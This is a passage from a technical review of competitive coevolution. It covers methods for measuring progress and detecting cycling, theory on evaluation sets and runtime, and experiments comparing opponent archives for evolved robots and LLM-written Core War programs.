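In Cartlidge and Bullock's experiments with rock-paper-scissors, both an irregular cycle and random drift produced tartan plots, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. Blurring the images and tracing the edges made the stripes of a regular cycle much clearer, but the two tartan plots remained hard to interpret. Checking the order of the strategies did distinguish the irregular cycle from drift, but it requires knowing which strategies to look for. That is easy in rock-paper-scissors but much harder with robot controllers.

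Clear stripes did appear in their simulation of three strains of bacteria that displace one another in a cycle. All three strains were present throughout, so the next strategy never had to arise by mutation. In most coevolutionary searches it does, so a lack of stripes is only weak evidence that a search isn't cycling.

### Master tournaments

CIAO plots leave out future opponents. In their predator-prey experiments, Nolfi and Floreano included them with a master tournament, in which every champion plays every champion from the other population. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes the result as two CIAO plots, one for each population, joined along the diagonal. A researcher who already has both plots therefore learns nothing new from the tournament, but the combined plot makes it easier to follow one champion's results through the whole run.

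They used a version of it on creatures competing for a box. In one run, population 2's champion from around generation 110 could beat every champion sampled from population 1, including the later ones. But population 2 soon replaced it with a creature that did better against population 1's champion at the time. Population 1 then evolved a type that beat the replacement but would have lost to the old champion. A designer with this table could recover the old champion.

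A full table for 500 generations takes 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon used only every tenth champion, which reduced the number to 2,500. This could miss events shorter than ten generations, but long-term trends remained visible and the table was easier to read.

Researchers often reduce the table further by averaging each champion's results, which can hide a cycle. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each of A's champions would win two, draw two and lose two of its six contests against B's champions. The averages would form a flat line, just as they would if A had never changed.

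In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) also object to the averages because they can rank a strategy above one that beats it. If strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. But a designer who wants the best average result should still prefer A.

### The dominance tournament

Stanley and Miikkulainen wanted to identify a series of strategies in which each one beats all those before it. Their dominance tournament works as follows:

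1. The champion of the first generation becomes the first dominant strategy. With two populations, this is the winner of a match between their champions.
2. The champion of each later generation plays the dominant strategies found so far.
3. If it beats all of them, it becomes the next dominant strategy.

They applied this to a duel between two simulated robots that collect food, where each tries to collide with the other when it has more energy. One robot counted as better than another if it won more of their 288 games, which consisted of two games for each of 144 food arrangements, with the robots swapping starting sides. Thirteen runs of 500 generations each produced between 11 and 19 dominant strategies per run, with an average of 15. Finding 15 dominant strategies takes at most about 8,000 matches, compared with 250,000 for a full master tournament.

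The method never counts a cycle as progress. If successive champions play rock, paper and scissors, rock and paper become dominant, but scissors does not because it loses to rock. However, the number of dominant strategies would then stay at two forever, as it would if the population had stagnated at paper. A new dominant strategy can also lose to earlier champions that never became dominant.

The number of dominant strategies is also hard to interpret. Suppose that quality is a single number and that each generation's champion is an unrelated random draw. The first champion sets a record, the next has a 1/2 chance of beating it, the one after that has a 1/3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. Over 500 generations, the expected number of records is

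1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8

If quality instead moves up or down by a random amount in each generation, the expected number of dominant strategies is about 25, so finding 15 doesn't by itself show that selection was working. Running the same tournament on a search with randomly chosen winners would give a baseline.

Stanley and Miikkulainen also examined how the robots behaved, and this evidence is more persuasive. In one run, a species began by following its opponent even when it had less energy than the opponent, which left it open to attack. It later learned to rest while its opponent wasted energy, and eventually to attack only when it was almost certain to win.

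### Comparing whole populations

Bader-Natal and Pollack (2004), in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, give two reasons why a champion may be a poor guide to its population. First, "best" usually means best against the other side's latest champion, but a search that uses Pareto optimality, for example, may have many individuals that count as best. Second, the champion's results reveal little about the rest of the population.

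Suppose a population has 25 candidates worth 50 each. If one rises to 60 while the others fall to 20, the champion improves, but the population's average drops to 21.6. Bader-Natal and Pollack give an example that looks like a success in a table of champions and a failure in a table of whole populations. A designer who needs only one good candidate might still be satisfied, but the rest matter if the search continues, because they supply many of the next parents.

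Their population-differential method, as Bader-Natal and Pollack define it, therefore uses everyone:

1. To compare a generation of candidates with a generation of tests, every candidate plays every test. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the program takes the average.
2. For each stored generation of tests, the program checks whether the newest candidates have a higher average than the oldest stored candidates. It records 1 if the newest are better, 0 if the averages are equal and −1 if the newest are worse.
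3. The mean of these values is the candidates' performance. The program calculates the tests' performance in the same way, and the overall measure is the mean of the two.

If the newest candidates do better than the oldest against three of four stored generations of tests and worse against the fourth, their performance is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the newest tests also do better than the oldest against every stored generation of candidates, the tests' performance is 1, and the overall measure is 0.75. An improvement of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.5, so in a noisy game, small random differences could have a large effect on the measure.

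Using everyone is expensive. These are the numbers of contests for 400 generations with 25 candidates and 25 tests, worked out from Bader-Natal and Pollack's formulas:

| What the program stores | Contests |
|---|---|
| Champions only | 180,000 |
| Everyone, all generations | 100,000,000 |
| Everyone, latest 50 generations | 23,437,500 |
| Everyone, every tenth generation | 1,000,000 |

They tried the method on runs with five kinds of behavior, which they call arms-race dynamics, lock-in failure, variation, disengagement and cycling. The first four runs used versions of the number game, and the measure closely followed the known objective fitness. The cycling example was rock-paper-scissors. This is good evidence that the method can detect failures as well as success, but the games were very simple and only one or two runs show each behavior.

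Whole-population averages can reveal disengagement that champions' results can miss, since a champion's win doesn't show whether the other candidates also won. If the average between two current populations is 1, every candidate beats every test, and selection has no differences in score to act on. But an average of 0 doesn't guarantee a gradient, because all the candidates could still have the same score.

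The amount of history stored also affects the result, as Bader-Natal and Pollack show by viewing one run with memories of 50 and 300 generations. When a cycle repeats every 40 generations, the newest population closely resembles the one from 40 generations earlier. If that is the oldest in memory, the measure will be near 0, as if nothing had changed. Comparing the newest population with one from 20 generations ago could instead show a gain or a loss, depending on the stage of the cycle.

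### Opponents from other runs

All these methods test candidates against opponents from their own run. Miconi and Channon liken this to confusing the training set with the test set in machine learning. They instead test candidates from independent runs against each other, so each candidate faces held-out opponents, which played no part in its training.

They took two runs with two populations each and sampled 50 champions from every population. Each champion then played the 150 champions from the other three populations. In one population, the champions from around generations 340 and 360 beat almost all 150. Champions from around generations 110 and 280 to 300 had equally perfect records within their own run but beat far fewer of the 150.

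In one run, a population had several champions that beat every sampled opponent from their own run. A population in the other run had no such champions, but after about generation 100 it did much better in the cross-tests, apparently because its rivals had been harder to beat.

Cross-testing requires at least one more run, which may double the computation for the search. It also works only if the runs find different strategies. Two runs with the same sensors, mutations and starting population may well develop the same weaknesses. Miconi and Channon's comparison covered only two runs.

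### Random samples of opponents

Held-out opponents can also come from a random draw from all possible strategies. *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Chong, Tiño and Yao, 2008) defines a strategy's generalization performance, G, as its average result against every possible opponent, weighted by how likely each is to come up. G is objective fitness when the solution concept is the best average result.

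They used a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cooperating less but both do better if both cooperate. With three levels of cooperation, a strategy that remembers one round needs a first move and a reply to each of the nine possible combinations of previous moves. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, few enough to play against all of them. With four levels there are 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion.

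For larger games, Ĝ is the average result against N opponents drawn at random. The formula is the same as for subjective fitness, but the opponents come from a fixed distribution instead of the current population, so Ĝ estimates a quantity that doesn't change during the run.

Chebyshev's theorem gives a limit on the error. If results lie within a range R, their variance is at most R²/4, which happens when half of them are at each end. Averaging N independent results divides the variance by N. The theorem states that the chance of an average being off by ε or more is at most its variance divided by ε², so

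P(|Ĝ − G| ≥ ε) ≤ R²/(4Nε²)

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, R is 1. With 2,000 opponents, the chance of an error of 0.05 or more is at most 1/(4 × 2,000 × 0.05²), or 5%. The formula doesn't include the number of possible strategies, so 2,000 opponents give the same bound for 17 billion strategies as for 59,049.

This limit holds for any distribution of results, but it is usually too cautious. Chong, Tiňo and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, use the fact that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. To be 95% sure of an error below δ, the researcher then needs about

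N = 1.96² × σ²/δ²

opponents, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. For wins and losses, σ is at most 0.5, so an error below 0.05 takes about 385 opponents instead of 2,000. If the strategy wins 90% of its games, about 140 are enough.

One way to compare two strategies is to have both play the same opponents and test whether the average difference in their results is larger than chance would explain. In one example, the strategies' true fitness values were 0.42 and 0.31. The difference was statistically significant in only four of ten samples of 50 opponents, but in all ten samples of 400.

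Chong and colleagues also used the smaller game to check ordinary coevolution against the true values. Over 30 runs of 300 generations, the best strategy's generalization performance fluctuated widely. When they used Ĝ itself as the fitness, with new random opponents in each generation, the large swings disappeared even with only 50 opponents. They acknowledge that this in effect turns coevolution back into ordinary evolution. Using Ĝ this way makes sense if random opponents represent what the designer cares about.

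Beating random opponents often proves little because most of them are weak, as most random chess players would be. Suppose that 99% of possible opponents are weak and two candidates beat all of those, but one wins 90% of its games against the strong opponents and the other wins 10%. Their average scores over all possible opponents, G, are 0.999 and 0.991, a small gap for such a large difference in ability. Chong and colleagues therefore built a second sample from the best strategies found in many separate random searches. As expected, coevolved strategies scored lower against these opponents.

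Rare weaknesses are also easy to miss. If one opponent in 10,000 can exploit a flaw, a random sample of 2,000 opponents has an 82% chance of including none that can. A good estimate of average performance is therefore little reassurance to a designer who wants to maximize worst-case performance.

The guarantees also assume that the strategy was chosen before the test. If a researcher tests 300 champions, each with a 5% chance of an error of 0.05 or more, about 15 of the estimates will probably be off by at least that much. The champion with the highest estimate may well rank first because of such an error, so it needs to be tested on a fresh sample before anyone relies on its score.

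### Which failures remain hidden

The methods differ in what they need and in what they can miss:

| Method | What it needs | Progress it measures | What can still pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIAO plots | Saved champions | Historical | Decline in the rest of the population; whether a tartan pattern is a cycle or drift |
| Master tournament | Saved champions and about twice as many contests as one CIAO plot | Historical, plus results against later opponents | Decline in the rest of the population; cycles, if the researcher looks only at averages |
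| Dominance tournament | Saved dominant strategies | Historical, against dominant strategies only | Losses to other old champions; why progress stopped |
| Population-differential method | Saved populations and many more contests | Historical, within the stored generations | Cycles that match the length of the memory; an outstanding or poor champion |
| Cross-tests | Two or more independent runs | Part of global progress | Weaknesses that the runs share |
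| Random samples | A way to draw opponents from all possible strategies | Global, for the average result | Rare weaknesses; poor play against strong opponents |

All of these methods also assume that each contest's result is correct. With a judge like Zhou's, a CIAO plot could show steady progress even if accuracy did not improve.

Even when the results are correct, opponents from the same run can share a blind spot that no table of that run's results can reveal. Opponents from another run might expose it.

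Random opponents would be even less likely to expose KataGo's problem with ring-shaped groups, since they would have to play well enough to create such a group in the right circumstances. Training an adversary, as Wang and colleagues did, can prove that a weakness exists. If the adversary finds nothing, however, the candidate may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

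## Which tests are enough to rank candidates correctly

Even if a designer could list every possible test, there would rarely be time to run them all, but ranking a particular group of candidates takes far fewer. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, de Jong and Pollack proved that for any n candidates, some set of at most n² − n tests produces the same Pareto-dominance ranking as the full collection. For 100 candidates, that is at most 9,900 tests, even if billions are possible.

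Pareto coevolution treats each test as a separate objective instead of adding the results together, and it selects candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If two candidates each do better than the other on some test, they are incomparable.

A test makes a distinction between x and y if x scores higher on it than y does. The order matters because a test that puts x above y can't also put y above x. A complete evaluation set contains enough tests to make every distinction among the current candidates that any possible test could make.

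Suppose that three candidates face four tests, and that no other tests exist:

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Test 1 puts a and b above c, test 2 puts a above b and c, and test 3 puts b and c above a. All three candidates pass test 4, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Therefore b dominates c, and a is incomparable with both.

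Tests 1, 2 and 3 form a complete evaluation set, and all three are necessary. Without test 1, b and c would tie; without test 2, b would seem to dominate a; and without test 3, a would seem to dominate both b and c. Using only test 3 would put c above a, although a passes three of the four tests and c passes two.

### Why n² − n tests are enough

One way to build a complete evaluation set is to keep, for every ordered pair of different candidates x and y, one test that puts x above y, if any such test exists. With n candidates there are n² − n ordered pairs, so the set has at most that many tests. In the example the limit is six, but three tests are enough because each makes two distinctions.

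Suppose that x dominates y on all possible tests. Then no test in the set ranks y above x. At least one ranks x above y, because the set makes every distinction that any test can make. So x also dominates y on the set.

Now suppose x dominates y on the set. If any possible test put y above x, some test in the set would too, and x wouldn't dominate y there. So no such test exists, and x dominates y on all possible tests.

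De Jong and Pollack's theorem also covers hidden qualities, such as the separate numbers in the number games, if we add the assumption that x is better than y on some quality exactly when some test puts x above y. This assumption fails if one of the qualities has no test that measures it, or if a test rewards something else, as Zhou's judges did when they accepted wrong answers that looked convincing.

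The theorem supports rewarding tests for the distinctions they make, as Ficici and Pollack did, rather than for winning.

### What the theorem leaves out

A complete evaluation set preserves dominance but not averages. If the collection also contained nine more copies of test 3, c would pass 11 of the 13 tests and a would pass only three. The copies make no new distinctions, so tests 1, 2 and 3 would still form a complete set, but on that set a passes two tests and c passes one. A designer whose solution concept is the best average result therefore can't just average over the set.

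The set can also leave out any test that every candidate fails. If every version of KataGo lost to the same adversary, games against that adversary wouldn't help to rank those versions. But those games would show whether a new version had fixed the weakness. So the set has to change as the candidates change, and adding one candidate to n others creates 2n new ordered pairs to check.

The theorem also gives no method for finding the tests. De Jong and Pollack guarantee a complete set only in the limit, if the program has some chance of generating every possible test and keeps each one that makes a new distinction. If only one of the 65,536 inputs separates two sorting networks, a program that draws inputs at random will need 65,536 draws on average to find it.

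Even a correct ranking may be of little use for selection, because many candidates may be incomparable. If quality has d independent dimensions and the candidates vary at random, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is 2/2ᵈ. That is 50% with two dimensions and about 0.2% with ten.

Luck makes this worse. Suppose x wins 70% of its games against every opponent and y wins 50%. If each plays the same 20 opponents once, there is a 96% chance that y will beat at least one opponent that x loses to. The two will then look incomparable, even though x is more likely to beat every one of them.

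### Keeping tests that make different distinctions

De Jong and Pollack built an algorithm called DELPHI on these ideas. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it dominates the old one on the current tests. A new test can replace only its own parent, and only if it makes all of the parent's distinctions and at least one more.

Experiments with DELPHI used several number games and measured success by a candidate's lowest number, so specialists did badly. In the hardest game, each player had five numbers, and the program compared a candidate with a test only on the dimension where the test was highest. Mutations also tended to lower the numbers, and 86% of those that raised one number lowered another.

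Over 100 runs, only DELPHI and a variant with the same rule for replacing tests kept improving on all five dimensions. The other methods neglected some dimensions and got worse. Two of them also rewarded tests for distinguishing between candidates, so this reward wasn't enough by itself. The replacement rule probably helped because a new test for one dimension couldn't replace an old test for a different dimension.

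DELPHI's rule for candidates suits problems with a single best candidate. De Jong and Pollack refer designers to a different method if they want a range of candidates with different strengths.

### A few underlying dimensions

Some tests are harder versions of others. In the example, every candidate that passes test 2 also passes test 1, so the two tests can share an axis. A candidate's position on this axis is how many of the two tests it passes. Test 3 needs a second axis because candidate c passes it but fails test 1, while candidate a does the opposite.

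| Candidate | Axis 1 (tests 1 and 2) | Axis 2 (test 3) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

These two coordinates are enough to recover every result in the original table. They also make the ranking easy to see, since b is ahead of c on the first axis and tied with it on the second. Bucci, Pollack and de Jong formally defined this kind of structure in *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure*.

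The reduction can be much larger in a real game. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A strategy specifies a move for every position that could come up. In a version with one row of one match and another of three, multiplying the number of options at each position gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 144 strategies.

Many of the 144 first players and 144 second players get identical results, because they differ only in positions that never arise or in moves that don't affect who wins. Merging these duplicates leaves six types of first player and nine types of second player, which reduces the number of results from 20,736 to 54. If the second players serve as tests, two axes are enough to recover all 54 results.

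Some games simplify less well. In rock-paper-scissors, if only wins count, each move loses to just one other. No test is a harder version of another, so the three tests need three axes. Luck can add axes too, because a strong player's accidental loss to an easy opponent breaks the order of difficulty.

### Estimating contests from relatives

Finding distinctions or axes requires a table of how candidates did on tests, and filling in that table often takes the most computation. In *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning*, Garbus, Willkens and colleagues (2024) play only some of the contests and estimate the other results from how relatives did.

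In the main method, every individual plays all the parents on the other side, but children don't play each other. The program estimates the result between two children by averaging the results of two contests it has already run: the first child against the second's parent, and the first child's parent against the second. In the sorting experiment, each side had 100 parents and 500 children, so this method took 110,000 contests per generation instead of the 360,000 needed to play every pair.

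The method worked well for sorting networks. With the same number of contests, it found networks that sorted all the current test inputs sooner than full evaluation did. It then shortened them to just over 70 steps, about the same length as full evaluation achieved. The time spent on evaluation and estimation fell from about 2.4 to 1.6 seconds per generation, a smaller proportional drop than in the number of contests.

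It also did better than full evaluation in a number game that compared players on one dimension. But in a version where a player had to match its opponent on every dimension, the populations disengaged in run after run. They didn't disengage with full evaluation, or when the program chose contests by dividing each population into random groups.

Garbus and colleagues suspected that a lack of contests between children caused the disengagement. Adding some of these contests delayed disengagement but didn't prevent it. The random groups kept the populations engaged, even though their estimates were less accurate on average. So a smaller average error doesn't guarantee that the estimates preserve the distinctions needed for selection.

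### Free lunches in self-play

The results so far concern how to evaluate one group of candidates. Less has been proved about how well a whole search will do. Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem states that all search algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, if none of them tries the same point twice. But their paper *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* shows that this isn't true of self-play when the aim is to choose a champion with the best worst-case result.

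In their example, a player has two moves, the opponent has two replies, and every payoff is either 1/2 or 1. They treat the 16 possible payoff tables as equally likely. Suppose that in practice games against reply 2, move 1 earned 1/2 and move 2 earned 1. Move 1's worst payoff is then certainly 1/2, while move 2's is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, so it averages 3/4. A rule that picks the move with the higher expected worst payoff therefore does better on average than one that picks the other move from the same evidence.

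The choice of practice games matters too. Suppose there are ten moves, ten replies and ten practice games, with payoffs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an expected worst payoff of 0.123 for trying one move against all ten replies, 0.100 for trying each move against one reply, and 0.091 for no practice.

These averages give equal weight to every payoff table, and most tables have no pattern. In a real game, results against some opponents usually help predict results against others. The theorem shows that some methods can be better on average, but it is therefore weak evidence about which method to use for chess or sorting. Wolpert and Macready find that the original theorem still holds in biological coevolution, where no champion has to face a final opponent.

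### How long a search takes

Runtime analysis gives more specific results by studying how the number of contests a search needs grows with the problem size, n. Polynomial growth, such as n³, is often manageable, but exponential growth soon makes the search impossible to finish. Doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies n³ by 8 and 2ⁿ by about 10¹⁵.

Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, studied a game in which each candidate and each test is a string of n bits. If the candidate has X ones and the test has Y, the candidate's payoff is

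Y(X − βn) − αnX

The candidate maximizes this number and the test minimizes it. The solution is X = βn and Y = αn, but the incentives lead in a circle around it. When Y is below αn, the candidate gains by losing ones. Once X falls below βn, the test gains by adding ones, and once Y rises above αn, the candidate gains by adding ones.

Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, draws two candidate-test pairs at random. It copies the first pair if neither member would do worse against its partner than the corresponding member of the second pair would. Otherwise it copies the second pair. It then flips each bit with a small probability. Lehre proved that this gets close to the solution in polynomial time under three main conditions:

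- The solution must be near a corner, with very few ones in the candidate and more than about 80% ones in the test.
- Each population must have at least 2,000 × ln n members, which is over 9,200 for n = 100.
- Mutation must flip fewer than about 0.012 bits per string on average, so only about one string in 80 changes at all.

With suitable settings, the algorithm in Lehre's experiments found the exact solution regardless of its location, so the first condition seems to be a limitation of the proof. But the theorem covers only the time until a solution first appears. It doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will identify it as a solution or keep it.

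When the mutation rate is above ln 2, or about 0.69 flips per string, the same algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time on any problem that doesn't have too many solutions. Even the most successful string is copied an average of fewer than two times per generation, and above this rate fewer than half of the copies escape mutation. Each string therefore leaves, on average, less than one exact copy of itself. A common default in evolutionary algorithms, one flip per string, is above this threshold.

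In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023) used a mutation rate of 0.3 flips per string in a security game where an attacker and a defender compete for resources on limited budgets. They had no proof that the algorithm would be fast on this game. They proved that deciding whether a strategy can reach a given payoff against even one fixed opponent is NP-complete, so probably no method solves every case in polynomial time.

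In *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, Lehre and Lin (2024) studied tests that a candidate can only pass or fail. Candidates and tests are bit strings, and a candidate passes if it has at least as many ones as the test, much as in the basic number game. Their algorithm keeps one candidate and one test. It alternates between them, making many mutated copies of one and keeping the copy that does best against the other. They proved that if mutation is rare enough and there are enough copies, the candidate and test stay close together and both approach all ones in polynomial time. To simplify the proof, they started both strings at all zeros.

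By contrast, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time to get equally close. But Lehre and Lin had it evolve the candidate and test together as one string, which scored 1 if the candidate passed and 0 if it failed. Once the candidate passed, a harder test could not raise the score. Ordinary evolution would have a much better chance if a designer could write a fixed series of tests, each slightly harder than the last.

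Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, extended the theory to games with noisy payoffs. Lin's algorithm estimates the payoff table, adds random, mostly optimistic changes to it, and finds the best mixture of moves for the altered table. It switches to this mixture if the mixture has a better worst-case payoff than the current one. Lin proved that the player's average shortfall from the equilibrium payoff approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, if the true payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and large random errors are rare.

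The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. For a game with three moves per player, Lin's formula allows an average shortfall of more than 1 after 10,000 rounds, but payoffs range from 0 to 1, so the shortfall cannot exceed 1 anyway. After a million rounds, the limit is about 0.13. In Lin's experiments, the algorithm did better than several established methods for such games.

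## How well archives and varied opponents work

Most of those guarantees cover small or artificial games. For robots, board games and computer programs, designers rely on remedies they can test only by experiment. Many of these remedies change which opponents a candidate meets.

### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew proposed one of the best-known remedies in 1997. Evolutionary algorithms often copy the best individuals unchanged into the next generation to preserve good genes. In a passage that Nolfi and Floreano quote, Rosin and Belew give a second reason to save individuals, which is to go on testing others against them. Their hall of fame works as follows:

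1. After each generation, the program permanently stores a copy of each population's champion.
2. To score a new candidate, it draws opponents at random from all the champions stored for the other side.
3. Selection then works as usual, based on the candidate's average result.

In some versions, candidates play every stored champion, which soon takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidates and one champion added in each of 1,000 generations, this requires about 50 million contests, compared with one million if each candidate plays ten randomly drawn champions per generation.

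The hall of fame favors historical progress. If the current prey all run around, a predator that can only ambush does well against them but loses to the stored prey that stayed still. So a new strategy spreads only if it works against a broad sample of past opponents.

Nolfi and Floreano tried a hall of fame on the simulated robots that had cycled between strategies. Each robot still faced ten opponents, but they were drawn from all earlier generations instead of only the latest ten. Across ten runs, the champions' average results against the champions of all generations rose steadily. The same broad strategies appeared as before but lasted longer, so evolution could refine them. Champions from the hall-of-fame runs tended to do better when they met champions from the original runs, but their advantage was smaller than the rising averages suggested, and results varied a lot between runs.

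### Selection tied to one run's history

Once the prey had cameras, however, ordinary coevolution led to lasting improvement even without the hall of fame. Adding the hall of fame further improved results against champions from the same run, especially for the prey. But when champions from separate runs were tested against each other, those from ordinary coevolution tended to win.

In the cross-tests, hall-of-fame prey did better than ordinary prey against hall-of-fame predators, but worse against ordinary predators. They may have adapted to the kind of predator that hall-of-fame runs produce, although results again varied widely between runs.

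Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that current opponents matter less as the hall of fame grows. If a robot's ten opponents are drawn at random from all g earlier generations, an average of 100/g of them come from the latest ten. That is five opponents at generation 20, one at generation 100 and 0.1 at generation 1,000. At generation 100, about a third of robots meet no opponent from the latest ten generations.

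Miconi and Channon describe a problem they call ossification, in which a growing part of the selection process becomes fixed and candidates become tailored to the history of one run. The candidates can then get better at beating their own past opponents without getting better at beating opponents from other runs.

Varied surroundings can also make cycling less likely. Nolfi and Floreano tested robots without the extra camera in five arenas with different shapes and obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden switch of strategy that loses this ability is less likely to succeed. Some runs improved for a long time, but the average rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations.

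There may be no strategy that beats every opponent. Nolfi and Floreano froze some of their best coevolved robots and evolved new opponents against them from scratch. In three of the four settings they discuss, the new opponents reached perfect or nearly perfect results. If every strategy has a simple counter, no archive can produce an unbeatable robot, though it may still produce one that does better on average.

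### Smaller and more varied archives

An archive can discard some champions. In 2005 de Jong introduced MaxSolve, an archive method for designers who want the best average result. As Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe it in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, the program receives new candidates and opponents at each step, discards duplicates, and replaces the worst candidates in the archive with any new ones that do better.

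De Jong's method guarantees that the archive's solutions never get worse by this standard, provided the supply of new candidates and tests is diverse enough. Otherwise, the archive may lack the test that would reveal a mistake, as when C replaced D in the earlier table. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, add that the guarantee doesn't cover the size-limited version of MaxSolve, which is the practical one.

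Simione and Nolfi also describe a variant that Samothrakis, Lucas and Runarsson used for the board game Othello. A new player enters the archive only if it outperforms every player in it, and it then replaces the oldest member. This works only in games without luck, because luck could let a weak player in after a few fortunate wins.

Several populations can also share an archive. Each population evolves separately, but all add their champions to the archive and draw opponents from it. If the populations find different strategies, the archive reflects several evolutionary histories instead of one.

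### The generalist method

Simione and Nolfi's own method has no archive. It is similar to the use of a validation set in machine learning, where a designer checks a model on data that it didn't train on and rejects changes that help only on the training data. There are two populations of 80 robots, and one side evolves while the other stays fixed:

1. The program sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which candidates do well against them. It picks the best opponent from each group.
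2. For each of these ten opponents, it picks the candidate that does best against that opponent.
3. The ten candidates evolve against the ten opponents for 100 generations.
4. The program then ranks the evolved candidates and the 80 original ones by their results against all 80 opponents, with more credit for doing well against strong ones. The best 80 survive.

Suppose that a candidate scores 0.5 against everyone. After evolving, it scores 0.7 against the ten training opponents but 0.45 against the other 70. Ignoring the extra credit for strong opponents, its average falls to

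(10 × 0.7 + 70 × 0.45)/80 ≈ 0.48

so the evolved version ranks below the original. The filter is not perfect, because a loss of 0.02 against each of the other 70 would still leave the average higher than before.

Simione and Nolfi tested the method on predator and prey robots in five runs of 150,000 generations each. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Predators improved significantly up to generation 80,000, and prey up to generation 120,000, when measured against opponents from the final generation.

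In a control experiment, every candidate evolved against all 80 opponents, with none set aside for a later check. This produced no clear historical or global progress, so meeting many opponents isn't enough if they all change along with the candidates. But the control also changed how many robots evolved at once, so the missing check may not be the only reason it failed.

A simpler version of the method picked opponents by average score instead of by group and gave no extra credit for doing well against strong opponents. It also led to long-term progress, but its robots did worse in cross-tests than those from the full method.

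The 70 extra opponents influence which candidates survive, so they are not strictly held out. They also come from the same run as the other ten, so all 80 may fail to expose the same weaknesses in candidates.

### Four methods on the same robots

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods on a similar problem. Simulated round robots, 17 centimeters across, moved in a 3-by-3-meter arena. The prey could drive slightly faster than the predators. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

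Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps, including any steps spent on extra checks. In every generation, the program made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent robot and played each copy against ten opponents. It then adjusted the parent's neural network toward the better copies.

At the end, Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from each run. All 40 predators then played all 40 prey:

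| Method | Source of opponents | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Hall of fame from one population per side | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Archive of up to 25,000 opponents, with weaker ones removed | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Hall of fame shared by ten populations per side | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Current population, with regular checks against all 80 opponents | 0.572 | 0.720 |

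The generalist method was significantly better than each of the others for both predators and prey. The shared archive was significantly better than the ordinary one. Nolfi and Pagliuca also conclude that the shared archive was better than Maxsolve*, but neither difference between these two methods in direct cross-tests met the paper's threshold for significance.

They also divided each run into ten phases and tested robots from every phase against opponents from all the others. All four methods made progress in the long run, but only the generalist method improved in every phase. These results are averages over ten runs, so individual runs may still have had setbacks.

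It isn't clear how much of the generalist method's advantage comes from discarding narrow improvements. The generalist method kept 80 parents per side, while the shared archive had ten and the other two methods had one. A larger and more varied population might have helped by itself. The comparison also has no version without an archive or a filter, so it doesn't show how much any of the four methods improves on ordinary coevolution.

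Even the generalist champions had weaknesses. Two of the predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods, but each scored below 0.5 against the remaining one. Another generally effective predator spun harmlessly in place when it faced a prey that moved back and forth.

### Programs with a growing list of enemies

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested a growing history of opponents on programs written by a language model. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The goal is to crash the other warriors and be the last one running.

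Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, using GPT-4.1 mini to write and alter the code. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But on average each one did so against only 27.9% of them, so the evolved warriors were clearly overspecialised.

They then ran the full method 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. In each round, the language model evolved new warriors to fight all the earlier champions at once, and the best one became the next champion. Over the rounds, the champions beat or drew with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not faced in training. One of the strongest champions beat 80% of them and drew with another 4%.

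Kumar and colleagues also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to fight. They counted cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There were 77% fewer cycles with a history of ten champions than with only the latest one.

However, results against the human-written warriors improved over the rounds for every length of history, even when each new warrior fought only the previous champion. The experiment is good evidence that a longer history reduces cycling, but weaker evidence that it makes programs more general. In all versions, each round's search also started from all the earlier champions, so old strategies were still available as parents even if they no longer served as opponents.

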